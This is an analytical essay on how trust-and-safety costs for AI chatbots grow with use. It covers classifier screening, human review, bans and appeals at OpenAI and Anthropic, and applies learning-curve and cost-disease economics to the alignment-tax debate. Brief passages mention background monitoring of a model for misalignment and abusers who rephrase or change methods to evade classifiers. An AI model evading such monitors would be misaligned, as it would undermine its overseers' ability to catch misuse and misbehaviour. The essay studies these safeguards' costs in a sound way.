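# Trust-and-safety costs that grow with the use of AI products

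## The safety work that continues after an AI product is released

Trust and safety is the work online companies do to deal with unwanted content and behaviour on their products. Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy, discuss how it grew from an improvised practice on the bulletin boards of the 1980s into a field with its own institutions and standards. Companies that sell AI chatbots now do this work too. Some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude ask for help with fraud, malicious software or violence, some upload illegal images, and some open a new account as soon as they lose the old one.

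Trust-and-safety operations detect, review and act on harmful use of a deployed product. For as long as the product is on sale, software and staff screen conversations, close accounts, hear appeals and occasionally call the police. No AI company appears to publish a full figure for what this costs. OpenAI and Anthropic do describe their procedures, sometimes in detail, including how the work is divided, but the cost of each step mostly has to be inferred from those descriptions.

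### Training, testing and operations

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a filing under the European Union's law on online services, separates "safety-by-design" from "safety by operation". Safety-by-design means training the model with a written set of principles and human feedback so that it declines harmful requests by itself. This spending is part of the alignment cost, which is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make an AI system behave as intended. Once a model has learned to refuse requests for malware, each refusal costs about the same, however many requests it receives.

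Testing before release is also separate from operations. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours probing its capabilities, and two virologists from the outside group SecureBio spent about ten hours on adversarial testing. Those hours would have been the same however many people later used the product.

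According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 model answers difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That should reduce the harm done by each attempt at misuse, but a person or an automated system still has to decide whether the account behind the attempt stays open. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals alongside safeguards that do not come out of training, namely classifiers (models that sort material into categories such as allowed and harmful) and "offline detection and threat disruption".

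Part of what companies spend on safety operations after release also improves later training. OpenAI drew some of its test requests for Astra from real use, and Anthropic passes problems found in live traffic back to the staff who train its models.

### One conversation from screening to the police

In a hypothetical case, a man spends an evening writing to a chatbot about his former employer. He first asks about employment law, then about who works late in the building, and ends with a sentence that might be a threat.

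Software screens all the content that users send and receive. OpenAI runs an internal version of its moderation tool over prompts, replies and uploads, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. Anthropic pays for the computing, and the amount is not trivial. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the engineering problem as processing trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) while limiting both the computing load and action against harmless content. Some tools come from other organizations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles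 lists of abuse material. What OpenAI pays for them, if anything, is not public.

The software passes the questions on employment law, but the last message leads it to flag the conversation as possibly breaking the rules. An automated response can follow immediately. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply. Anthropic can also steer Claude's answers by adding instructions to the hidden text that guides them, and according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, it may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules.

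None of this needs much more computing, but it can drive customers away, because classifiers produce false positives, flagging some harmless items as harmful. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers make this error and also miss some harmful items. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more harm, but it also annoys more innocent customers and creates more work at later stages, so setting the threshold is a budget decision as well as a safety decision. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underrated the severity of what they screened, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. The adjustment probably made the filters stricter, which would have increased the number of flags even if people's behavior stayed the same.

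A flag can also start with a user's report. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company reviews such reports and closes some without action, though even these take up review time. How reliably OpenAI reviews reports is disputed. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form. CCDH titled its account *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used one invented account, but it is a reason to read the companies' descriptions as statements of intended procedure, since a company can also save money on a step by doing it slowly or not at all.

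A single ambiguous sentence proves little, so a second automated check can look at more context. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal misuse by an account whose conversations look harmless individually. It uses this method to monitor for possible cyber abuse and to monitor Claude's operation of a computer. OpenAI uses software to record each account's violations.

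OpenAI has also set a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, to check the exchanges of its main models. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reported that testers spent around 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations about biological risk to develop this monitor for the models o3 and o4-mini. In a simulated trial the models then declined 98.7% of risky prompts. The trial left out users who rephrase after a refusal, and for them OpenAI said it would go on relying on human monitoring. The 1,000 hours were a single outlay, whereas the monitor has to run on every exchange it covers. (Neither company claims that every flag gets a second automated look; some probably go straight to a person.)

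Now a person reads the man's messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's fullest account of the process, describes how trained staff assess the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses people because software may detect a worrying signal but miss the intent, and this man may be planning something or may just be venting. The company pays for the reading time, training, secure systems that limit what reviewers can see, and senior staff who check the reviewers' accuracy.

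It is not entirely clear how many flags get this treatment. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, trained staff assess a conversation when it is flagged. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Transparency & content moderation* that its team "may review" flagged content. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews, with people handling edge cases and auditing the automated systems. The difference matters a good deal for cost, because staff time grows with the number of flags if someone must read each one, while a company whose staff see only edge cases and samples has some freedom to decide how much review to pay for.

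If the reviewer finds a violation, the company can warn the user or restrict, suspend or ban the account. In its European filing for 2024, OpenAI reported that software sends the warnings and may close the accounts of repeat offenders, though human reviewers typically identify the individual violations behind a closure. A ban creates more work, because OpenAI tries to find the user's other accounts and prevent the user from opening new ones. It also ends the customer's payments. The loss can exceed one subscription, because under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* the company can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

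The man may appeal by asking the company to reconsider. At OpenAI, a person reviews appeals against account closures, and OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints. Anthropic's Safeguards team takes appeals through a web form and received 398,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic's appeals page has also carried a notice that replies were slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. The notice is small but direct evidence that more use produced more correspondence than the existing staff could answer at the usual speed.

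Very few conversations go further. When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured risk criteria, consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and notifies the police if the danger to others looks imminent and credible. This is the most expensive way to handle a single conversation, and almost all of the expense is skilled labour.

OpenAI and Anthropic report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. Both compare uploaded images with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known material. When a classifier at OpenAI flags possible CSAM, a moderator reviews it before the company reports it. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026) describes a hash match leading to a report and a notice to the user, and does not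 mention human review before the report. The two processes are not directly comparable, because a match with a known image needs less judgement than a classifier's guess about a new one, and Anthropic has since added a classifier for new material. Still, the comparison suggests that staff time can depend heavily on the kind of detection a company uses.

Authorities also create work for AI companies by requesting user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for account data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has committed to evaluating whether each one complies with the law.

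Some of this work begins without a flag. OpenAI's investigators search for accounts that could be used in scams. Anthropic's staff watch hacker forums and social media. The company's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) mentions an outside vendor that gathers public intelligence and alerts the company to abuse of its platform.

### Fixed, variable and stepped costs

Growth affects the cost of each step differently. Writing a policy is a fixed cost. Anthropic's rule on election misinformation takes the same work to write whether it covers one million conversations or one billion, although a new product or a new kind of abuse will require the company to revisit it. Screening messages is a variable cost, because each additional message needs a little more computing. Opening a night shift is a stepped cost, because the company pays nothing extra while the day staff can cope and then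 pays for a whole shift at once.

Staffing one seat for eight hours every night takes 2,920 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time employees, so a night shift with two seats needs three people. The advertised salary for Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, which includes reviewing flagged content, is $170,000 to $200,000. At that rate, the shift would cost roughly $510,000 to $600,000 a year before benefits and office space. The true figure may be well below this, since the advertised job also involves designing automated enforcement, and a contractor's reviewers would presumably earn less. Neither company has published its shift pattern.

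The three kinds of cost add up to a simple formula. Let *m* be the number of messages in a month, *F* the fixed cost, *v* the cost of screening one message, *r* the share of messages that reach a human reviewer, *k* the number of cases one shift can handle in the month, and *s* the monthly cost of a shift. Then

total cost = *F* + *v* × *m* + *s* × (*r* × *m* ÷ *k*, rounded up to a whole number of shifts).

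Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 100,000 reaches a reviewer and a shift can handle 10,000 cases. At 900 million messages there are 9,000 cases, and one shift is enough. At 1.1 billion there are 11,000, and the company needs a second shift. Use has risen by 22%, but the cost of shifts has doubled. As use keeps growing, the cost per case falls until the second shift is full.

The unit cost, or spending per message, is the total divided by *m*. As *m* grows, the fixed part shrinks towards zero and the unit cost approaches a floor of about *v* + *s* × *r* ÷ *k*, though total spending keeps rising. The unit cost can therefore fall for years without anybody getting better at the work, because the cost of the same policy team is spread over more messages. This differs from a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Lowering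 the floor requires cheaper screening, cheaper or faster reviewers, or fewer cases per message.

Hiring alone does none of those things. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, told the *Scaling Laws* podcast that most trust-and-safety workers would not call for simply hiring more of them. He favours design changes that prevent bad interactions, such as limits on how many people a new account can contact. These changes lower *r* in the formula. Abusers can raise *r* again by changing their methods, and a company raises it when it lowers a threshold or adds a rule.

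### Four measures of use

The formula is based on the number of messages, but use can also be measured in at least four other ways: by the number of users, conversations, tokens, or actions taken by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser). These can grow at very different rates. If a programmer stops asking a chatbot questions and instead gives an agent a day's work, the number of users stays the same and the number of conversations may fall, but the tokens and actions multiply.

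The cost of bans, appeals and finding duplicate accounts grows with the number of accounts. The cost of human review grows with the number of conversations that software flags. The cost of running classifiers grows with the number of tokens, possibly more than proportionally. OpenAI has noted that some risks emerge only over a long conversation or across several. If a classifier rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives, ten messages of equal length require 55 message-lengths of screening (1 + 2 + … + 10), compared with ten if it reads each message once. Engineers can avoid much of this extra computing by storing intermediate results or working from summaries, but neither company says how much it does so.

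The actions of AI agents add a cost that user counts hardly reflect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide for developers, the company's systems monitor that model in the background for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its makers or users intended, and raise alerts when necessary. The amount of monitoring depends on what the agent does, even when few people use it.

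Counting accounts can also understate the number of users. Other businesses build Claude into their own products through an API, which lets software call the model directly, and one API account may represent thousands of people. Anthropic bases its warnings on the level of violations across the whole account. Its *API Safeguards Tools* offers these customers free filters and, as part of its most comprehensive set of measures, advises them to set up their own human review. Other companies therefore bear some of the cost of preventing abuse of Claude, and that cost would not appear in Anthropic's books.

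How does total spending on trust-and-safety operations change as each of these kinds of use grows? And do arguments that safety becomes cheaper with practice leave out this spending?

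## What a learning curve does and does not predict about recurring costs

The learning curve goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane building costs by the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) illustrates the steady fall in labour with individual planes. The eighth plane took 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% as much as the fiftieth.

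Economists call this regularity Wright's law and write it as

*c*(*N*) = *c*₁ × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the number of units produced so far, *c*(*N*) is the cost of the latest unit, *c*₁ is the cost of the first, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls at each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−*b*). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow such curves, uses this definition. Hirschmann's aircraft have a learning rate of 20%, which makes *b* about 0.32.

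### Unit cost and total cost under growth

A learning curve predicts the cost of one more unit, but a company's budget also depends on how many units it pays for. A factory that builds twice as many planes at 80% of the old cost per plane spends 1.6 times as much as before.

The same reasoning works for any steady growth. If output per month grows by a constant percentage, cumulative output ends up growing by the same percentage, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) finds that real production data behave roughly this way. Monthly output is then a fixed fraction *g* of cumulative output, or *g* × *N*. Multiplying it by the unit cost gives monthly spending:

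*g* × *N* × *c*₁ × *N*^(−*b*) = *g* × *c*₁ × *N*^(1−*b*)

When *b* is below 1, the exponent 1 − *b* is positive and spending rises with output. At *b* = 1 spending is flat, and above 1 it falls. Since *b* = 1 corresponds to a learning rate of 50%, total spending falls only if the unit cost more than halves at every doubling.

Total spending stays flat only if unit cost halves each time output doubles, which is a demanding requirement. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, quotes the Boston Consulting Group, which built its business on the learning curve and claimed in 1968 that all costs fall by about 20–30% with each doubling of output, without limit. Even at those rates, spending would grow by 40–60% each time output doubled.

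Wright stated the rule for the average cost of all the planes built so far, as Ahern and Ritschel (2025) note in a paper on defence budgets. The version for single units came later. The choice between the two matters little at ordinary learning rates, because if the average falls as *N*^(−*b*), the latest unit costs (1 − *b*) times the average, and monthly spending still grows as *N*^(1−*b*). In Wright's version, though, a 50% learning rate would make every unit after the first one free, so total spending could never fall under steady growth.

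It is much less certain that practice causes the fall in unit cost. Wright offered three explanations for his data, and Thompson points out that only one is unambiguously learning by an organisation. The others could also describe ordinary economies of scale, as when a company spreads a policy team's salaries over more conversations. Growth makes the causes harder to separate, because when output grows exponentially, a cost that falls with output also falls by a steady percentage every year. A rule based on time alone (Moore's law, applied to costs) then fits about as well. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) cites a comparison across 62 product data series in which Wright's law did only marginally better than Moore's. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that governments have nevertheless often treated the link between output and cost as causal, and subsidised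 production to push an industry down its learning curve.

Whether an AI company's total screening bill rises or falls can depend on why the cost per conversation is falling. Suppose that cost falls 30% a year because chips and models get cheaper, regardless of what the company does. If use grows by 50% in a year, the bill rises by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If use grows by only 30%, the bill falls by 9%. Under Wright's law, slower growth in use would also slow the fall in cost, and the bill would rise in both cases at any learning rate below 50%.

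A company's total spending on review can rise while the share of its revenue spent on review falls. That share equals the review cost per conversation divided by the revenue per conversation, so it falls whenever the cost per conversation falls faster than the revenue. Practice can lower the cost per conversation in the same year that growing use raises total spending.

### A staffing example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot handles 1 billion conversations a month and one in 20,000 goes to a human reviewer. At 10 minutes each, those 50,000 cases take about 8,300 hours. If each reviewer works 140 hours a month, the company needs about 60 reviewers.

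If traffic and the cumulative number of cases both grow tenfold, the company needs about 600 reviewers with no learning. At a 20% learning rate, the time per case drops to 4.8 minutes and the company needs about 284 reviewers, still almost five times the original team.

| Learning rate | Minutes per case after tenfold growth | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 595 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 419 |
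| 20% | 4.8 | 284 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 182 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 60 |

The last row shows how demanding the 50% threshold is. To keep the team at 60, reviewers would have one minute to read each possible threat in context and decide what to do about it.

The figure of 284 also depends on timing. If traffic jumped tenfold overnight, for instance after a popular launch, the staff would have no more experience than the day before, and the company would need nearly 600 people at once. If it had handled 600,000 cases by then, a year's worth at the old rate, it would take almost eleven months at 500,000 cases a month to reach a total of 6 million, when the time per case would fall to 4.8 minutes.

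Practice can reduce the number of cases as well as the time each one takes, for instance if engineers learn to remove false positives before a person reviews them. If each doubling cut both the minutes per case and the share of conversations sent to review by 30%, the cost per conversation would fall by 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), just enough for total spending to start falling. Cuts of 20% each would lower the cost per conversation by only 36%.

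Suppose each reviewer costs $8,000 a month and each conversation brings in one cent. The original 60 reviewers cost $480,000 a month, or 4.8% of $10 million in monthly revenue. After tenfold growth with a 20% learning rate, 284 reviewers cost about $2.3 million, or 2.3% of $100 million. But if competition has cut revenue to 0.4 cents per conversation, the same team costs 5.7% of revenue, a larger share than the original 4.8% even though reviewers have become more efficient.

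### What alignment researchers count

Researchers usually call the cost of alignment the alignment tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising it. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the point where aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness.

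According to LessWrong, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making others easier to align. Costs should fall under the second approach, but because of research, not simply because a company serves more customers. Wright's factories, by contrast, lowered their costs by building more planes.

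Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, comes closer to arguing from practice in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He divides the alignment tax into performance, development and time to deployment.

A performance tax is a loss of ability caused by alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing a model needs at the time of use to make up the loss. If an aligned model always has to generate two answers and pick the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax for generating four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%, though by his own definition it should be 30%, because one of the four is not extra.)

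Development taxes are the initial cost of aligning a model, including researchers, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size.

The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a finished pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. Leike reports that the process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because his team could reuse data and code. That looks like learning by doing, but a single comparison of calendar time is not enough to estimate a learning rate. Leike also warns against extrapolating from it, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

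Trust-and-safety operations fit awkwardly into this scheme. The computing for a classifier that screens every conversation resembles a performance tax, because it recurs with every use. If classifiers needed 5% as much computing as the answers they check, the company would pay something like a 5% tax for as long as it sold the product. A reviewer's salary has no obvious place. Leike counts human labour under development, but that labour helps to train a model and does not grow with the number of customers afterwards. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses the headings performance, cost and date, and a reviewer's salary would fit more easily under cost.

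Others expect the alignment tax to be low or even negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment has made almost all leading models more capable. It gives the example of GPT-4, which is far more useful than the base model. This is a reasonable point about what customers get from training, but we can't infer from GPT-4's capability how many people OpenAI needed to handle appeals.

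### The argument from ignored costs

The suspicion that falling-cost accounts leave something out can be written as an argument:

1. Trust-and-safety operations recur for as long as a product is on sale.
2. The amount of work follows the volume of use.
3. Practice does not make the work cheaper fast enough to offset that growth.
4. The work belongs in alignment cost.
5. Therefore, an account in which alignment cost falls with practice leaves out a cost that grows.

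The procedures that OpenAI and Anthropic describe leave little doubt that the work recurs. Models might one day refuse harmful requests so reliably that most abusers give up, but legitimate users could still be flagged by mistake, and someone would have to review their appeals. Leike wrote that finding an "indefinitely scalable" solution to alignment would be a one-time development cost. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts that picture, in which safety spending can stop once a solution is found, with one in which a roughly constant fraction of resources goes to safety forever. He treats both as special cases of a tax that varies with how capable a technology is. Operating costs also depend on how many people use a model, even if its capability stays fixed.

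Review work doesn't grow exactly in proportion to volume, because a company can change its thresholds and some of its costs are fixed. But total spending on review still rises as long as cases grow steadily, however slowly, and the learning rate per case stays below 50%. Suppose cases grow only half as fast as traffic in percentage terms, so that tenfold traffic produces 3.2 times as many cases. At a 20% learning rate, the company in the example would then need about 130 reviewers, up from 60.

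The claim that practice will not lower review costs enough is plausible for total spending but quite possibly false for spending as a share of revenue. The 20–30% learning rate that the Boston Consulting Group claimed for industry in general would not stop total spending from rising, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from people reading conversations. A much lower rate may be enough to shrink the share of revenue, provided that prices hold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a learning rate for review. Measured falls in the cost of classifiers give some idea of what automation can do, but they cover only part of the work.

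The claim that this spending belongs in alignment cost is the weakest of the four. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, an assistant perfectly aligned with a fraudster would write the scam letter. Stopping the fraudster is a separate problem, which online services had long before chatbots. Bulletin boards needed moderators in the 1980s, and nobody counted their work as a cost of aligning the software.

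In a later post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano describes alignment as getting a system to try to do what its designer wants. If the designer forbids scams, an aligned model would refuse to write them, but whether to forbid them is a matter of company policy, and developers could choose differently. He worries that if people confuse alignment with these policies, their irritation with overcautious products could turn into hostility to alignment research.

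The definition of the alignment tax supports this reply. The tax is the difference between the cost of an aligned system and the cost of an unaligned alternative. A company selling the unaligned alternative would also have fraudsters among its customers, and would have to ban them or accept the consequences. Most of the cost of enforcement is therefore common to both systems and isn't part of the tax. Better alignment may even reduce enforcement costs, if a model that refuses to help with fraud attracts fewer fraudsters.

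Some writers use a broader definition, however. Hou and Green (2023) treat alignment as a set of problems at the individual, organisational, national and global levels, and apply their framework to AI content moderation. On their view a moderation policy is part of alignment, and arguably so is the cost of carrying it out. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepts Christiano's worry about a backlash but rejects the general idea that work on existential risks is separate from work on present systems. Even Leike's examples go beyond the narrow definition. He counts the conservative restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax because they got in the way of some legitimate users. It would be a little odd to include a restriction's effect on customers but not the cost of enforcing it.

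Some recurring work, such as monitoring a model for misalignment, is easier to count as an alignment cost than banning fraudsters is. Christiano might object, since he distinguishes alignment from other ways of controlling an AI with different preferences, such as locking it in a secure box. But OpenAI pays to monitor GPT-6 Astra because it cannot be sure that alignment has succeeded, and the amount of monitoring grows as the model does more. An estimate of alignment cost that omits this monitoring is incomplete, even if all the fraud cases belong in another category.

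The argument therefore counts against a claim that the whole cost of safety will fall with practice. It applies to only part of that cost when used against a claim about the alignment tax in the narrow sense, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

### Why practice may stop helping

The staffing example assumed that each doubling of experience would save as much as the last. That assumption may not hold in trust and safety.

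A fraudster whose account has been closed has every reason to find out what gave him away, so abuse cases can get harder as reviewers gain experience, which isn't a problem in assembling aeroplanes. *Desiderata for AI alignment* makes the broader point that software which works "well enough" often breaks down when it faces an adversary. Suppose a doubling of experience cuts the time per case by 20%, but abusers' new methods add 10% to it over the same period. The time then falls by only 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If the new methods add 25%, the time doesn't fall at all.

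This applies to some cases much more than to others. People who run scams or open new accounts after a ban learn from their failures. A novelist whose murder scene triggers a classifier is not trying to evade detection, so reviewers may keep getting faster at recognising such cases.

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol gave a reason to expect slow progress even without opponents. He divided the economy into activities where innovation steadily raises output per hour and activities where it does so only occasionally. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how much labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing the labour. In teaching or live music, people pay for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes a combined two and a half hours of its five players' time, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce that.

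In Baumol's model, workers in both sectors earn the same wage, which rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, such as manufacturing. If that is 2% a year, the extra output in manufacturing pays for the higher wage and the unit cost stays constant. In the other sector, output per hour does not change, so the unit cost rises with the wage, by 2% a year without limit. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, found that this "cost disease" contributed importantly to the slowdown of productivity growth in the postwar United States.

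Human review is only partly like a horn quintet, in which the players' labor is itself what the audience wants. Most users probably care whether a decision is right and quick, and would not mind if software made it. But a user who appeals and asks for a human reviewer wants a person's attention as well as a verdict. The wage effect is also slow. If wages rise by 2% a year, the cost of a case rises by about 10% in five years, while use of an AI product might multiply in that time.

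A related effect, which may matter more, is that total cost falls more slowly with each doubling when its parts improve at different rates. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on software and on people, and each doubling cuts the cost per conversation by 40% for software and by 10% for people. The first doubling cuts the total unit cost by 25%. After five doublings, people account for 88% of the remaining cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only about 13%. The total does not follow a learning curve even though both parts do, because the part that improves slowly makes up a growing share of it. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, Wright saw a similar difference in aircraft, where the cost of materials fell much less with experience than the cost of labour. In trust and safety, the cost of labour would probably fall less.

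Baumol was convinced that growing economies could afford to spend an ever larger share of their income on services like health care, according to *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022). By the same logic, a company with fast-growing revenue may be able to pay for many more reviewers, though its investors may be less patient than taxpayers.

Experience also loses value over time. Lapré's *Inside the Learning Curve* describes models in which organisations forget, so recent experience counts for more than older experience. Suppose the company in the example loses 5% of its accumulated experience every month, as staff leave and old cases stop resembling new ones. At a constant 50,000 cases a month, its useful experience can never exceed 1 million cases, because at that level it loses as much each month as it gains. The unit cost then stops falling, whereas under Wright's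 original law it would keep falling slowly for as long as the work continued.

When use grows exponentially at a steady rate, forgetting raises the unit cost but doesn't change how fast it falls, because useful experience still grows at the same rate as use. A sudden change of product does more damage. Reviewers who have learned to judge chat messages may find that little of their skill carries over to a log of 400 actions by an agent. If a new product made nine-tenths of their experience useless, the time per case in the example would rise from 4.8 minutes back to 10. Leike's warning that more capable models will outgrow today's alignment techniques describes the same problem in training.

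### Rationing review

All of this assumes that the company does as much review as it needs to. It can also choose to do less by raising the threshold for a flag, giving each case less time, or sending only a sample of cases to staff and letting software decide the rest.

Baumol expected something similar across the economy. When the cost of a service rises and customers can do without it, they buy less, and the service shrinks or its quality suffers. In his examples, fine restaurants and hand-worked furniture become luxuries, while amateurs take over other activities. Review is more vulnerable to this than restaurants are, because the people it protects often do not pay for it. The victim of a scam may never have used the chatbot that wrote the letter, and so cannot take his business elsewhere when the company cuts back on review. Legal duties and fear of scandal discourage such cuts.

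In the staffing example, the company could keep its 60 reviewers when traffic grows tenfold. At a 20% learning rate, they would review about 105,000 of the 500,000 cases and leave almost four in five unread. Total spending would stay the same, so the cost per conversation would fall by 90% while traffic and experience rose tenfold. A 50% learning rate would produce the same fall, so someone looking only at the budget might conclude that the company had become very good at safety. To distinguish faster learning from unread cases, an outsider would need to know how many flagged cases nobody read and how often the decisions were wrong.

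## What companies' published enforcement counts show

On their transparency pages, OpenAI and Anthropic list some of the cases they acted on, but not how many flagged cases nobody read. Both count reports of child sexual abuse material and government requests for data, and Anthropic also counts bans, appeals and overturns (decisions that reverse a ban). Anthropic's figures now cover four consecutive half-years, during which its business grew a great deal.

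### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

The table combines Anthropic's figures from February 2025 with its updates from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, the latest available. The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
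| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. If a reviewer works 140 hours a month, as in the earlier staffing example, spending one minute on each ban would have required about 226 full-time reviewers, and spending ten minutes would have required more than 2,200. Software therefore probably closed most of these accounts, at almost no cost for each additional one. The number of bans is a poor measure of spending because an account that investigators followed for weeks adds as much to the total as one of the hundreds that a spammer's script opened in a morning.

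Appeals are a better guide to labour, because each one is a request for Anthropic to look at a case again. The company doesn't publish how long that takes, or whether a person reads every appeal. If each one took ten minutes, the 35,000 appeals of early 2025 would have kept about seven people busy, and the 398,000 of early 2026 about 79.

Appeals have stayed at 3–5% of bans, even as bans rose 16.5-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If that rate holds, each additional million bans will bring roughly 35,000 appeals, enough to occupy seven more people for half a year. So although automating bans saves labour in issuing them, it creates more work handling appeals.

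The ratio of appeals to bans varies, though. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, bans fell by 37% and appeals by only 3%. Perhaps the number of throwaway accounts, whose owners rarely appeal, varies more than the number of real customers who object.

Practice could hardly have kept the appeals team at seven. Anthropic received 71,000 appeals in the year to June 2025, and its running total since July 2024 reached 521,000 a year later, which is almost three doublings. At a 20% learning rate, ten minutes per appeal would have become 5.3, and the company would still have needed about 42 people. To stay at seven, it would have had to cut the time per appeal by 57% at each doubling. That is even more demanding than the 50% needed under steady growth, because half-yearly appeals grew 11.4-fold while accumulated experience grew only 7.3-fold. (Any appeals from before July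 2024 would raise the required rate further, since the same new cases would then amount to fewer doublings.)

Appeals also succeeded more often. Anthropic reversed the ban in 3–4% of appeals until the end of 2025 and in 10.6% in the first half of 2026. That was about 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, compared with about 13,000 at the previous half-year's rate. The company may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have begun to issue more bans of a kind that users can easily disprove. Anthropic does not break down the reversals by reason.

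Whatever the cause, the average appeal probably took more work than before. A reviewer can quickly reject an appeal from an obvious scam account, but when an appeal succeeds, someone has to restore the account, and ideally an engineer finds out why the software made the mistake. A cheaper or more aggressive classifier can appear to save money in the detection budget while adding costs to the appeals budget.

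The overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but the real error rate is probably much higher, because more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number is likely between 42,000 and 1.2 million, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

### Comparing bans with use

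Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold over roughly the same year in which its bans rose 16.5-fold. The similarity suggests that enforcement grew in line with use, but revenue is a poor measure of the number of users. A large business may pay millions of dollars through one account, while someone who is banned from fifty free accounts adds fifty bans and no revenue.

Anthropic does not publish a user total. European law requires it to calculate its average monthly users in the EU, but for the six months to October 2025 it disclosed only that the figure was "well below" 45 million, the threshold for stricter duties. Without a user total, outsiders cannot tell whether a larger share of users broke the rules or Anthropic caught a larger share of those who did.

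Bans roughly doubled from the first to the second half of 2025, then rose almost eightfold in the next six months. Steady growth in use is unlikely to explain such a sudden increase, and customers' behavior is unlikely to have worsened that much in six months. A new detection system or a wave of accounts created in bulk would fit the figures better.

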